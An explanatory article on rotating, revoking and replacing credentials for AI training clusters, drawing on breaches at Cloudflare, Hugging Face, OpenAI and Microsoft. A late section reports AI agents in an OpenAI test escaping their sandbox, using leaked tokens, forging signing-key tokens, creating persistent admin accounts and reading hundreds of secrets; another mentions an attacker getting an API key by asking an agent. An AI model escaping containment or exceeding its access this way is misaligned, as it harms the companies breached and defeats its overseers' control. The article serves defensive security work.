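A log shows only the programs that used the key during the period it covers, so a week of logs may miss a script that copies the best checkpoints to an archive once a month, or a notebook that a researcher opens every few weeks. Both will fail after the rotation, possibly when the person who knows why is away. Giving each program its own key, as Hugging Face recommends for its tokens, leads to fewer of these failures because a key used by only one program is easy to trace.

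If the laboratory stores keys in its Docker images, it has to rebuild the images as well as update the running machines. Otherwise, if a machine fails on day 12 of the training run, the cluster software may start a replacement from an image that contains the old key. The replacement works normally during the overlap, so nobody notices the old key, but it cannot save after the overlap ends.

Many programs read a key once, when they start, and keep it in memory. Environment variables normally work this way, since changing one later does not affect a program that is already running. In a 30-day run, all 1,000 machines could still be using the old key on the last day. The laboratory could leave both keys valid until the run ends, but that may prolong a thief's access by weeks. It could also restart the run from its latest checkpoint. If this takes 20 minutes, the laboratory loses about 333 machine-hours,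 plus any work done since the checkpoint. The best solution is for the program to reread the key from a protected file before each save, but someone has to build that in before the run starts.

Tools for finding unused keys can accidentally disable keys that are in use. Cloudflare released a feature to show customers when each of their service tokens was last used, so that they could safely remove unused ones. The release accidentally overwrote other data about the tokens and invalidated the affected accounts' tokens, including those of accounts that several of Cloudflare's own services depended on.

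### Emergency rotation

A laboratory carries out a scheduled rotation with no particular reason to think someone has stolen the key, so a few days of overlap do little harm. In an emergency rotation, a thief has or probably has the old key and could keep using it until the overlap ends.

The thief may also use the overlap to steal the replacements. In late February 2026, attackers took a privileged token from the project behind Trivy, a free Aqua Security program that checks software for known flaws. The project's maintainers rotated their credentials on March 1. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a database of security problems in open-source software, the maintainers did not revoke all the old credentials at once, and the process lasted a few days. An attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new secrets as the maintainers issued them. Aqua Security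 says that the rotation was incomplete and that the attackers kept access through credentials that were still valid. Either fault would have let the attackers keep access. On March 19, they published versions of Trivy that stole credentials from the people who ran it.

Five days later, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that many programs use to call models from different AI companies. These versions collected credentials. An advisory passed on by Openwall (2026) links them to a token that LiteLLM had exposed through Trivy. They were available for only about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's account of the incident. But a program can download a package and send off its keys in seconds, so anyone who installed one of these versions had to begin an emergency rotation too.

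Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* therefore recommends reversing the routine order in an emergency by revoking all the credentials at the same time and then issuing replacements. Work that depends on the credentials stops until the replacements arrive, and how much this matters depends on the key. Machines that cannot save checkpoints can usually keep training, provided the program retries a failed save instead of crashing. If the new key takes an hour to arrive, the laboratory loses work only if a machine fails in that hour. Revoking the key that a serving system uses to load its models could cut off customers within minutes. A laboratory can work out in advance which keys it could revoke immediately, so that it doesn't have to decide during a theft.

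### Why one missed credential is enough

In October 2023, an intruder broke into the systems of Okta, a sign-in company, and obtained credentials belonging to its customer Cloudflare. Okta told its customers on October 19 to rotate their credentials, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*. Cloudflare wrote that month that its team had quickly identified the full scope of the compromise and contained it.

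Cloudflare failed to replace four of the thousands of credentials leaked in the Okta compromise. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff left one service token and three service accounts unchanged because they wrongly believed nobody was using them. On November 14, 27 days after the compromise, an attacker began trying these credentials. The attacker got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker, where they read about secret rotation and the company's response to the Okta breach. They also created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so that they would keep their access if Cloudflare removed the stolen one.

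The attacker then viewed 120 code repositories and prepared 76 of them for download. Cloudflare could not tell whether those 76 had left its systems, so it assumed they had. An automatic alert reached the security team on November 23, and the team disabled the stolen administrator account 35 minutes later. The credential had worked for 36 days after the theft. Cloudflare found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data or its global network, and CrowdStrike, the security firm it hired, found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. Even so, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, which occupied much of its technical staff until January 5.

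The mistake was to leave a credential enabled because nobody seemed to be using it. An apparently unused credential should be among the first to be disabled, since disabling it breaks nothing if it really is unused. If something does break, the team learns that the credential was still in use.

A team that relies on care alone will probably miss some credentials in a large rotation. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of dealing correctly with each credential, independently of the others. With 5,000 credentials, its chance of missing none is about 0.7%. It will miss five on average, and a thief needs only one that opens something useful. It is better for software to list every credential issued before the theft that the issuer still accepts, and for the team to work until the list is empty. This catches credentials that people have forgotten, but only at issuers that can produce such a list.

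### Hugging Face's Spaces secrets

Hugging Face lets people host small AI applications on its Spaces platform. An application often needs keys to other services, which its owner stores with Hugging Face as "secrets". In May 2024, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* reported that someone had gained unauthorized access to the platform and might have read some of the secrets.

Hugging Face had detected the access earlier that week. By the time of the announcement, it had revoked some of its own tokens among the secrets and emailed their owners. It therefore followed the emergency order, and applications that relied on a revoked token lost the access it gave until the owner created and installed a new one. The company also recommended that users replace any other key or token and switch to fine-grained tokens. TechTarget noted that the company did not say how many people were affected.

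The advice about other keys was important because an application's secrets can include keys from other companies, such as OpenAI or AWS, which Hugging Face could not revoke. Those keys stayed valid until their owners or issuers acted, and GitGuardian's retests of leaked keys suggest that many owners never do.

Hugging Face also removed tokens belonging to whole organizations, which made it easier to trace who had done what, and began protecting Spaces secrets with a key management service. It planned to retire its broad read and write tokens once fine-grained tokens could do everything they did, but its user manual still lists all three types.

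### OpenAI and the TanStack packages

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building web applications, according to TechNadu's *OpenAI Addresses TanStack NPM Supply-Chain Attack Impact*. The packages searched for credentials on the machines that installed them, including two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, published on May 13, says the attacker took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories that the two employees could access.

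Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications, which let a user's computer check that an application comes from OpenAI. The table shows how the company dealt with each kind of credential.

| Credential | OpenAI's response | What users had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Login sessions | Revoked | Nothing |
| Credentials in the affected repositories | All replaced by May 13 | Nothing |
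| Signing keys for Windows, iOS and Android | Replacement, with newly signed applications | Nothing |
| Signing certificate for macOS | Replacement, with the old certificate to be revoked on June 12 | Update OpenAI's Mac applications by June 12 |
| Customers' passwords and API keys | None, because the attack did not affect them | Nothing |

OpenAI replaced its internal credentials within two days but gave the old Mac certificate another 30. It wanted to give people time to update, because once it revoked the certificate, macOS would block new downloads and first launches of applications signed with it. Such an overlap would normally also give a thief more time to sign a fake version of ChatGPT. OpenAI reduced this risk by working with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's approval of an application, and macOS by default blocks applications that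 lack it. Existing applications kept working, while a newly made fake would run only if the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

This is a good way to shorten the thief's access without shortening the users' transition, but it depends on a second check that few credentials have. Nobody else approves each request that a program makes with an API key, so if a laboratory leaves a stolen key active for another 30 days, the thief can keep using it throughout that time.

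The certificate that OpenAI replaced in May was only weeks old. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes an earlier attack, on March 31, in which a malicious version of another package ran in the system that signed OpenAI's Mac applications. OpenAI thought the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate but replaced it as a precaution, and on April 10 told users to update by May 8. Mac users then faced two deadlines five weeks apart. Rotation stops the use of a stolen credential but does not protect its replacement. OpenAI had begun to introduce protections against malicious packages after the first attack, but the two employees' computers did not have them yet.

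OpenAI reported no misuse of the stolen credentials and no evidence that the attacker had reached customer data. This was its own assessment, made two days after the attack with help from an outside firm. Another company's experience suggests treating such early statements with some caution. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was hit by the same attack on the same day and also rotated its credentials. It believed the rotation was complete but had missed one credential, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). An attacker first used that credential on May 14, the day after OpenAI's statement, then copied all of Grafana Labs' code repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

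The company confirmed the theft at 17:39 UTC on May 16. In just under two hours, it replaced or suspended every credential it knew to be affected, but it took another 28 hours to find and deal with all the others that the attacker might have reached.

### Routine rotation as practice for emergencies

Google Cloud recommends rotating keys at least every 90 days, partly because a thief may take days or weeks to find a leaked key. This reason is weak for keys that leak in public, because thieves may try them within seconds. A 90-day limit also adds little protection for other keys when the owner notices thefts within about three weeks.

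The better argument for regular rotation is that it keeps the replacement procedure working. Ilac makes this point, and Google Cloud agrees that customers with an established process can act faster when they suspect a theft. If a team has never replaced its checkpoint key before a theft, it will discover the monthly script, the old images and the programs that never reread their keys all at once, while the thief is using the key. Regular rotation would have exposed most of these problems earlier.

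But each rotation can also cause an outage. If a laboratory replaces 500 keys by hand four times a year and makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 rotations, it will have two outages a year on average. Google Cloud advises against using expiry dates to force the rotation of service-account keys, because a key that expires before anyone has replaced it can stop a system. Under the two-key procedure, if the replacement is late, the old key stays valid for longer and the system keeps running.

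Routine rotation prepares staff for only part of an emergency. They learn to find a key's users and distribute a replacement, but they revoke the old key last, whereas in an emergency they should revoke it first. They also usually replace one key at a time. A team that knows only this procedure may hesitate to revoke first, or may take days over a job that should take an hour. Laboratories should therefore also practise revoking a whole group of keys at once, preferably on a test cluster, and measure how long it takes before everything works again.

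On balance, routine rotation is worthwhile for keys that many machines share, if software rotates them and checks which key each machine is using before disabling the old one. Rotating hundreds of minor keys by hand every 90 days is harder to justify, and a laboratory would often do better to replace them with credentials that software renews automatically. Grafana Labs made a similar change after the attack. It froze non-critical code changes and let them resume in each repository only after the team had reviewed it and switched it to short-lived, narrowly limited credentials.

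## Short-lived credentials issued to each job

A job can use its platform token, which identifies it, to obtain credentials that last about an hour. Engineers call this workload identity federation. The job stores no long-lived key, so the laboratory has none to rotate. According to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026), Google Cloud introduced the term in 2021 and other providers then adopted the practice. No single standard defines it, so the details vary between providers.

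### One job, step by step

Suppose each machine in the 1,000-machine training run also sends text to an OpenAI model, which checks it for errors. The laboratory manages its machines as a Kubernetes cluster. An administrator first registers the cluster with OpenAI and writes a rule that lets the training program act as one OpenAI service account. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho describe what then happens inside the cluster, and OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* describes what OpenAI does.

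1. The scheduler assigns the job to a machine. The kubelet, a Kubernetes program on every machine, asks the cluster's central server for a token for that job.
2. The central server signs a JWT that contains the issuer (this cluster), the subject (the job's service account in the cluster), the audience (OpenAI's API) and an expiry time.
3. The kubelet starts the job and puts the token in a file that the job can read.
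4. The job sends the token to OpenAI, along with the ID of the OpenAI service account it wants to use.
5. OpenAI verifies the signature with the cluster's public keys, checks the expiry time, and compares the issuer and audience with the administrator's settings. It then checks the subject against the administrator's rule.
6. OpenAI returns an access token that lasts at most an hour, and the job sends this with each request.
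7. Before the access token expires, the job reads the current platform token from the file and repeats the exchange.

The job gets into its storage bucket in the same way, using a second platform token whose audience is the cloud's token service.

Each check in step 5 blocks a different misuse. Anyone can run a Kubernetes cluster and sign tokens with any subject they like, so OpenAI must accept tokens only from issuers that the customer has registered. The audience check stops a company that receives one of the job's tokens from using it elsewhere. Without this check, someone at the experiment tracker could exchange the token that the job sent there for access to OpenAI.

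The subject check separates the training job from everything else in the cluster, and it is the easiest one to get wrong. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let a rule end in a wildcard. A rule that accepts "system:serviceaccount:research:*" covers every service account in the research group's part of the cluster, including those that run notebooks. Anthropic warns customers that an overly broad rule grants more access than they intend.

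Each machine has its own token, but all 1,000 normally share one service account at the provider. If the laboratory disabled that account to stop one stolen token, it would also stop the other 999 machines. The laboratory may not need to disable the account, because the stolen access token expires within the hour.

### How long the platform token lasts

An access token's one-hour limit gives little protection if a thief has the platform token, because the thief can keep exchanging the platform token for new access tokens until it expires. Kubernetes lets a program request a token with a chosen audience and lifetime. The default lifetime is one hour, the minimum is ten minutes, and an administrator can set a maximum.

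Kubernetes extends the token it supplies to programs by default to a year, because many older programs read the token only once, when they start, and would break if it expired sooner. The 365-day specimen is one of these tokens. Its "warnafter" time is about an hour, and a program that still presents the token after that time has failed to read its replacement. The default token's audience is the cluster itself, so a provider that checks the audience will refuse it. The audience is an optional condition in Anthropic's rules, but an administrator should always include it.

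Kubernetes can also tie a token to the job it was issued for, so that deleting the job invalidates the token. But Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho note that a service detects this only if it sends the token to the cluster for review.

An OpenAI access token expires no later than the platform token that the job exchanged for it. An Anthropic access token may last up to twice the platform token's remaining life, within a limit that the customer sets. If a thief steals a platform token and exchanges it with 30 minutes left, the OpenAI access lasts at most 30 minutes, while the Anthropic access can last up to 60. The difference is small, and the extra time means that jobs need to renew less often.

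Very short-lived platform tokens can make frequent renewal necessary. In an example from OpenAI's instructions for customers on AWS, AWS identity tokens last at most five minutes. The OpenAI token issued in exchange can't last longer than that, so each machine would have to make at least 8,640 exchanges in a 30-day run. Anthropic could issue a ten-minute token in exchange for the same AWS token.

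The table compares the standard settings for several kinds of short-lived credential, including some described below.

| Credential | Standard lifetime | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes token requested for one service | 1 hour | At least 10 minutes |
| Kubernetes token supplied by default | 1 year | The program should reread it hourly |
| SPIRE identity token | 5 minutes | The operator chooses |
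| SPIRE certificate | 1 hour | The operator chooses |
| AWS role credentials | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 12 hours |
| OpenAI exchanged token | Up to 1 hour | Never longer than the platform token |
| Anthropic exchanged token | 1 hour | 1 minute to 24 hours, and at most twice the platform token's remaining life |
| Vault database login | 32 days | The operator chooses |
| OpenSSH certificate | No end date | The signer chooses |

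Three of these entries have long lifetimes, so engineers who adopt Vault or SSH certificates to get short-lived credentials have to set a short lifetime themselves.

### Clouds and SPIFFE

A program on a cloud machine without Kubernetes can usually get an identity token from a fixed local network address. OpenAI's *Google Cloud* guide uses this method, so the customer doesn't have to store a Google service-account key. But any other program on the machine that can reach the address may also be able to get a token. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho write that the method's security relies heavily on isolating the network.

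SPIFFE, the open standard for identifying programs, suits laboratories that use several clouds or their own data centers. SPIRE is a widely used implementation. A program asks SPIRE's software on the same machine for an identity without presenting a password or key, so it doesn't need one credential to obtain another. SPIRE examines the requesting process, using information from the operating system and labels from the cluster manager, and issues either a signed token or a certificate with a private key.

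The check can cover which program is running as well as where. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Dynamic Ephemeral Credentials* explains that the software can compare the program's code with an expected fingerprint. An intruder who starts a different program on the machine then gets no credential, but one who takes control of the training program passes the check. The article also reports that Uber has run SPIRE on more than 10,000 machines, which suggests the system can handle a large training cluster. The article's writer works for BeyondTrust, a security vendor.

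Federation is particularly useful for automated build systems. Avirneni (2025), in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, points out that many teams in a company often share one such system, which has broad permissions in the company's cloud accounts. A key stored there may therefore be available to many people's code. A federation rule can instead limit tokens to builds from a single repository and branch. OpenAI's example rule requires the main branch of a named repository, so builds from other branches cannot obtain a token.

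### Token exchange as a standard

RFC 8693, an internet standard, defines the format of a token exchange. The program sends a "subject token", states its type and asks for a new token. The reply contains the new token, its type and its lifetime. OpenAI and OpenRouter follow this format, though OpenRouter offers federation only to customers on its Business and Enterprise plans. Anthropic uses an older standard, RFC 7523, in which the program presents its signed JWT as proof that it should receive an access token. For a training job, the two standards work in much the same way, and the providers' software libraries handle the differences.

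Organizations that use a common token format must still establish trust with each other. *Federating Trust Perimeters* notes that someone must register every outside issuer by hand with every service that will accept its tokens. A laboratory with five clusters and four outside services could need 20 registrations. OpenAI allows an organization 50 identity providers and 50 service-account rules for each provider, which is plenty for most laboratories but too few to create a separate rule for every job.

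### Temporary database logins

Many databases accept only a username and password, but a secrets manager, a service that stores and issues credentials, can still give each job its own temporary login. With HashiCorp's Vault, the job presents its platform token and Vault checks it. Vault then uses its own administrator login to create a database user with a random password, gives the job the username and password, and deletes the user when the agreed period ends. This makes Vault's administrator login a more valuable target for a thief than any job's temporary login.

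The database looks up the user at each new login, so deleting the user prevents further logins with a stolen password. If each of the 1,000 machines has its own database user, an administrator can cancel one without affecting the rest. This is an advantage over a self-contained token.

HashiCorp offers a Vault add-on that creates a new OpenAI service account and key whenever a program requests one, and revokes them after a period of seconds to hours. This helps with software that accepts only an API key, although anyone who obtains a key can still use it until it is revoked.

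### SSH certificates for people

Engineers also need to log in to the machines. With ordinary SSH keys, giving 50 engineers access to 1,000 machines requires 50,000 copies of public keys, and an administrator must remove 1,000 of them when one engineer leaves.

With SSH certificates, each machine instead holds the public key of the laboratory's certificate authority. At the start of the day, an engineer signs in to the company's identity system with a security key. The authority then signs a certificate containing the engineer's SSH public key, the accounts the engineer may use and an expiry time, perhaps ten hours later. The machine checks the authority's signature and makes the engineer's computer prove it has the matching private key.

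If the engineer leaves the company, the authority stops issuing them certificates and the last one expires that evening. An administrator may still have to end open sessions, because OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, checks the certificate at login and does not close the connection when the certificate expires. Someone who logged in five minutes before it expired could stay connected for days.

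### Binding a token to a private key

A one-hour access token is normally still a bearer credential, but two standards can bind it to a private key.

RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS, a form of encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. When the issuer creates the access token, it includes a fingerprint of the program's certificate. The service that receives the token compares this fingerprint with the certificate used for the connection and refuses the request if they don't match. A thief who has only the token can't use it, because the connection also requires the certificate's private key.

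RFC 9449 defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The program creates a key pair, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. With each request, the program sends a newly signed message containing the time, the address and type of the request, and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks this message against the key identified in the token. DPoP does not require client certificates and works even when a load balancer ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the service.

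Either method would stop a thief who copied a token from a chat log or a public dataset, but neither would have fully protected METR, whose attacker obtained an API key by asking an AI agent for it. Without the private key, the attacker could not have used a bound credential from another computer, but might have persuaded the agent to send the requests instead. Even if a hardware module prevents a thief from copying the private key, an intruder who controls the machine can still use the key there.

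OpenAI's certificate option offers less protection than RFC 8705 because it checks the access token and the client certificate separately, without binding them together. Suppose an intruder controls one machine with a valid certificate and finds another machine's access token in a shared log. RFC 8705 would block the intruder's use of that token, but OpenAI's checks may not. OpenAI's checks would still stop a thief outside the laboratory who has no accepted certificate.

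OpenAI does not check revocation lists or OCSP during the exchange. If someone steals a client certificate and its private key, the laboratory cannot rely on the issuer's revocation to stop new exchanges. The laboratory has to change its settings at OpenAI, for example by disabling the service-account rule that the certificate matches.

Restricting network addresses is simpler and also works with ordinary keys. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* explains that customers can list the addresses from which the API should accept requests, and that the API then rejects requests from any other address, even if the key is valid. This would stop most thieves who find a key on GitHub, but not an intruder inside the cluster, and it is awkward for researchers who work from many places.

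### A deployment across more than 100 clusters

Researchers at the security company SentinelOne tried federation in the company's production systems, according to Help Net Security's *A new way to think about zero trust for workloads*. These systems, more than 100 Kubernetes clusters on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, had previously used thousands of long-lived keys for service accounts, users and applications. In the new design, a program gets a signed token from its own environment and presents it to another cloud, which returns a temporary credential limited to a specific purpose.

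The new credentials lasted less than an hour. SentinelOne reported that the average lifetime fell by more than 99% and that compliance audits took 80% less time. Developers who needed access from one cloud to another got it in minutes instead of days.

The 99% figure shows very little, because replacing any key that lasts more than 100 hours with a one-hour token produces the same reduction. The time savings are more informative, because they suggest that federation can make developers' work easier as well as safer. But the company reported these savings from its own systems and did not compare them with similar clusters that kept their old keys over the same period. Some of the improvement may have come from tidying up permissions during the move.

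None of these results measures thefts, so the security case still rests mainly on the exposure-window calculation.

### What model providers accept

The main model companies adopted federation only recently. OpenAI introduced it for its API on May 26, 2026, and extended it to certificates on August 29. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced federation's general availability on June 17. Neither company has withdrawn its ordinary API keys.

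| Provider | Alternative to a stored key | Ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federated identity | Can have no end date unless an administrator sets a maximum |
| Anthropic | Federated identity | Can have no end date |
| Google | Google Cloud access tokens, which programs outside Google can obtain by federation | Some keys with access to Gemini had worked for years |
| AWS Bedrock | Temporary AWS role credentials | AWS user access keys have no end date |
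| Hugging Face | Build systems can publish models without a stored token | Work until the owner deletes or refreshes them |

OpenAI added expiry dates for project API keys on September 10, 2026. Its *Production best practices* strongly recommends setting one but does not require it. Administrators can enforce a maximum lifetime for new keys, and since September 15 they have also been able to block the creation of new keys.

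Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* describes a similar control, which is off until an administrator enables it. If the maximum is set to 90 days, a key requested without an end date expires after 90 days. The policy does not change existing keys, and Mistral AI sets no deadline for replacing them. A laboratory that turns on such a policy still has to find and replace its old keys, which have had the most time to leak. Anthropic's key-management interface makes this search easier by showing each key's expiry date and marking keys that never expire.

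Other cloud companies have made temporary keys more convenient. Customers who use Claude through Anthropic's platform on AWS can generate API keys that last 12 hours by default. Oracle introduced keys with two interchangeable secrets, each of which can have its own expiry date (*Use API Keys for OCI Generative AI Models*, 2026). This suits the two-key rotation procedure.

Administrator keys should have the tightest limits, but they do not always have them. According to OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console*, the expiry setting for keys that manage companies' ChatGPT workspaces can default to "Never", and a key's expiry date is fixed once the key is created. OpenAI's federated tokens do not work with the separate administration interface for its API platform, so a program that manages API accounts still needs an admin key. Anthropic's equivalent interface accepts federated identity.

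A program can also keep using an old key after an engineer sets up federation. Anthropic's software libraries look for an API key in the environment before they try federation, so if the old key is still there, the program uses it and everything appears to work. Anthropic advises customers to check which credential the program is using, remove the key everywhere, check again and then revoke the key. OpenAI's coding agent Codex instead chooses federation over a stored key if either of its federation settings is present. This is safer, since an incomplete setup is more likely to produce an error than to leave the old key in use.

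### Credentials for a single agent task

An AI agent that fixes one bug may need to read a repository, run tests in a cloud account and propose a change. It is better to give the agent a new credential for each task, limited to what the task needs, than to give it the engineer's own token. Sharing the engineer's token is quick, but that token probably gives access to many other repositories and stays valid long after the bug is fixed.

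Token exchange, as defined in RFC 8693, can record delegation in a token that identifies both the agent and the engineer whose authority it is using. A repository can then limit the agent to actions that the engineer may take, and its logs can show which of the two acted. The Identity Defined Security Alliance recommends also tying the credential to a task ID and to the isolated environment in which the agent runs. It acknowledges that nobody can always predict which permissions an agent will need. A laboratory can give the agent read access at first and issue a separate credential when the agent has a change to submit.

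The service that receives an agent's token has to check whose agent it is. With Anthropic's federated agent access, customers configure their systems to accept Anthropic as an issuer and to check that the token's subject belongs to their own organization. Without the second check, a system might accept an agent working for another of Anthropic's customers.

Codex supports federation in beta, and an administrator can map an automated job to a ChatGPT user or a service account. A service account is normally the better choice because it can have fewer permissions than a person. OpenAI's *Admin API* guide also shows settings that limit the lifetime of an incoming platform token and check its unique ID. With the lifetime limit, an administrator could refuse a year-long token even if its signature were valid.

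A job's credential should stop working when the job ends. According to the Identity Defined Security Alliance, short-lived credentials become invalid as soon as the program that holds them stops. This is true only if each service checks with the issuer or receives a notice.

The remedy is to issue tokens that last much less time than the task may take, and to renew them only while the agent is working. Suppose a task may take four hours but finishes in 20 minutes. A four-hour token would remain valid for another three hours and 40 minutes. With ten-minute tokens, a copied token would work for at most ten minutes after the agent finished.

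When cleaning up after an agent, the laboratory should first stop it and remove its permission to request new tokens, and then revoke any credentials it still holds. If the laboratory revokes them while the agent is running, the agent may obtain more. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Agents API has let an agent schedule its own follow-up work. A follow-up the next morning should start with a new credential and a new check of what the agent may do, so that the previous day's access does not have to stay open overnight.

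Finally, someone has to look for anything the agent created that could still give access. An AWS storage link expires with the credentials that signed it, but an API key or database user may have no end date and can keep working after every credential issued for the task has expired.

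## Keys that can issue other credentials

A one-hour token limits a thief to an hour of access only if the thief cannot get another token. Most short-lived credentials come from an issuing credential, which is a key, token or role that can make or obtain further credentials. Issuing credentials usually last much longer than the credentials they produce. A thief can therefore keep renewing access until the last issuing credential they hold expires or is revoked.

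### Renewal chains

Suppose an engineer signs in to her laboratory's model store. The login service gives her program an access token that lasts an hour and a refresh token that lasts 30 days, and the program uses the refresh token to get a new access token every hour. The login service signs each access token with a private key that has no expiry date.

A thief who copies the access token loses access within the hour. A thief with the refresh token can keep getting access tokens for up to 30 days, and the last one may work for an hour after that. A thief with the signing key can forge a token for any user without the login service, and can use it for as long as the store accepts the key. The one-hour limit doesn't prevent this, because the login service sets it when issuing a token, and a forger can choose an expiry date ten years away. The store could refuse any token with a lifetime of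 more than an hour, but the thief could then forge a new one every hour.

| What the thief holds | How long access can last | What revocation cancels | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 1 hour | That token, if the store checks with the issuer | The engineer's refresh token |
| Refresh token | 30 days and 1 hour | Renewals for one login | Access tokens already issued, for up to 1 hour |
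| Control of a machine with a cloud role | As long as the thief controls the machine and it has the role | Current sessions of the role, on every machine that shares it | Accounts and keys the thief created |
| Signing key | No limit | Every token signed with the key, genuine or forged | Refresh tokens and API keys in the issuer's database |

Many issuers protect refresh tokens by replacing them at each use. If a thief copies the engineer's refresh token and uses it first, her program later presents the old one. The issuer detects the reuse, infers that two parties hold copies, and cancels the whole series. But if the engineer has moved to another project and stopped using the program, nobody presents the old token and the thief can continue. An issuer that starts a new 30-day period with each replacement also needs an overall limit that runs from the original login, or whoever holds the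 latest token can keep renewing it indefinitely.

A machine role may have no stored secret to revoke. An administrator can detach the role from one machine, which stops renewals there but leaves the current credentials working until they expire. AWS also lets an administrator deny every request from sessions of a role that began before a chosen time. This blocks a thief's current credentials almost immediately, but if 1,000 machines in a training run share the role, it also blocks the other 999 until they get new credentials. A thief who still controls a machine can get new credentials too.

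Stolen signing keys are the hardest to deal with because the issuer has no record of the tokens forged with them and so cannot revoke those tokens one by one. If services check only signatures and dates, the issuer has to make those services reject the key.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. AI agents powered by the models got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test tasks. OpenAI later published a technical report that traces the credentials the agents used.

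The agents began with credentials that other people had leaked. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. All 14 still worked and had write access, and the agent shared them with the others. If someone had revoked the tokens when they first became public, the agents could not have used them as their first credentials. They might well have found others, since agents in an unrelated workload had found and used six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May.

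From July 11, the agents took credentials belonging to Hugging Face's own systems. *Every credential was a read* (2026), by Delinea, which sells access-management products, draws on a detailed timeline that Hugging Face published. One stored object held 136 keys, and the agents read them all at once. They used one of these keys to register devices on Hugging Face's private network 181 times. Cancelling a key like this normally prevents new registrations but leaves the registered devices connected, so staff have to remove them separately. Another credential, which was shared across clusters and belonged to the "system:masters" superuser group, gave the agents administrator rights on two clusters within a second.

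The agents also took a key that Hugging Face used to sign JWTs and made valid tokens with it. According to Delinea, investigators saw these tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. According to OpenAI's report, however, a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material was used to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account on July 12. OpenAI could examine records of what its agents did, so its account is probably more complete.

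Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says the company revoked and rotated the affected credentials and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also advised users to rotate their access tokens. That was sensible for anyone whose token might have leaked, but it could not stop forged tokens, which do not depend on the user's own. Only Hugging Face could stop those, by replacing its signing key, which it did. The disclosure mentioned access to "several credentials", which considerably understated the extent of the access.

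OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already rotated two of them. The matching credentials and other shared evidence showed that the companies were probably investigating the same incident.

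Willison (2026) wrote in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, but he didn't give a number. It matters whether Hugging Face had revoked two or all of them, because an owner can rotate only the credentials it knows or suspects a thief has taken. Cloudflare missed four of its own after the Okta breach. A list recovered from the thief's storage gives the owner an independent way to check for credentials it missed. Any working credential on OpenAI's list that Hugging Face had missed would have remained usable for a week after the intrusion ended.

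### A copied signing key inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked Artifactory, which OpenAI used to store software packages in its research environment. On June 26 they obtained an administrator token and used it to create two administrator accounts, which could outlast the token. OpenAI found signs of the compromise on July 5, took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version the next day.

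On July 13, agents copied the private key that the rebuilt system used to sign administrator tokens. They used it to forge a token, which the system accepted. OpenAI did not notice at the time.

Six days later, agents in a separate test run, using a different model, found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage. They used it to make a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI implies but does not state in its report that this was the key stolen on July 13. The July 19 agents did not need an earlier token that was still valid or software left running on the system. Even if every administrator token had expired after five minutes, they could have regained access just as easily.

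Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment. On July 19 the agents had also used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager. In practice, a login that can read a secrets manager can issue credentials, even if it cannot sign anything, because the secrets it reveals keep working after the login expires.

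### Microsoft's signing key from 2016

Microsoft had a similar but much larger problem in 2023. A hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer email accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, the group used tokens forged with this key to get into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

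Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and infrequently, until a major cloud outage linked to this manual work led it to stop replacing them entirely. It had already automated the process for business accounts but, by 2023, had not yet done so for consumer accounts as it intended. No alert told staff that an old key was still in use. Services therefore still accepted the key 27 months after its planned retirement, when it was about seven years old, far older than NIST's draft guidance suggests for a signing key.

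*Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese* (Schneier, 2023) quotes Microsoft's description of the stolen key as "inactive". Microsoft presumably meant that it no longer signed new tokens with the key. But retiring a signing key takes two steps. The issuer stops signing with the private key, and then services stop accepting signatures that match the public key. Only the second step stops a thief from using the key, and Microsoft had not taken it.

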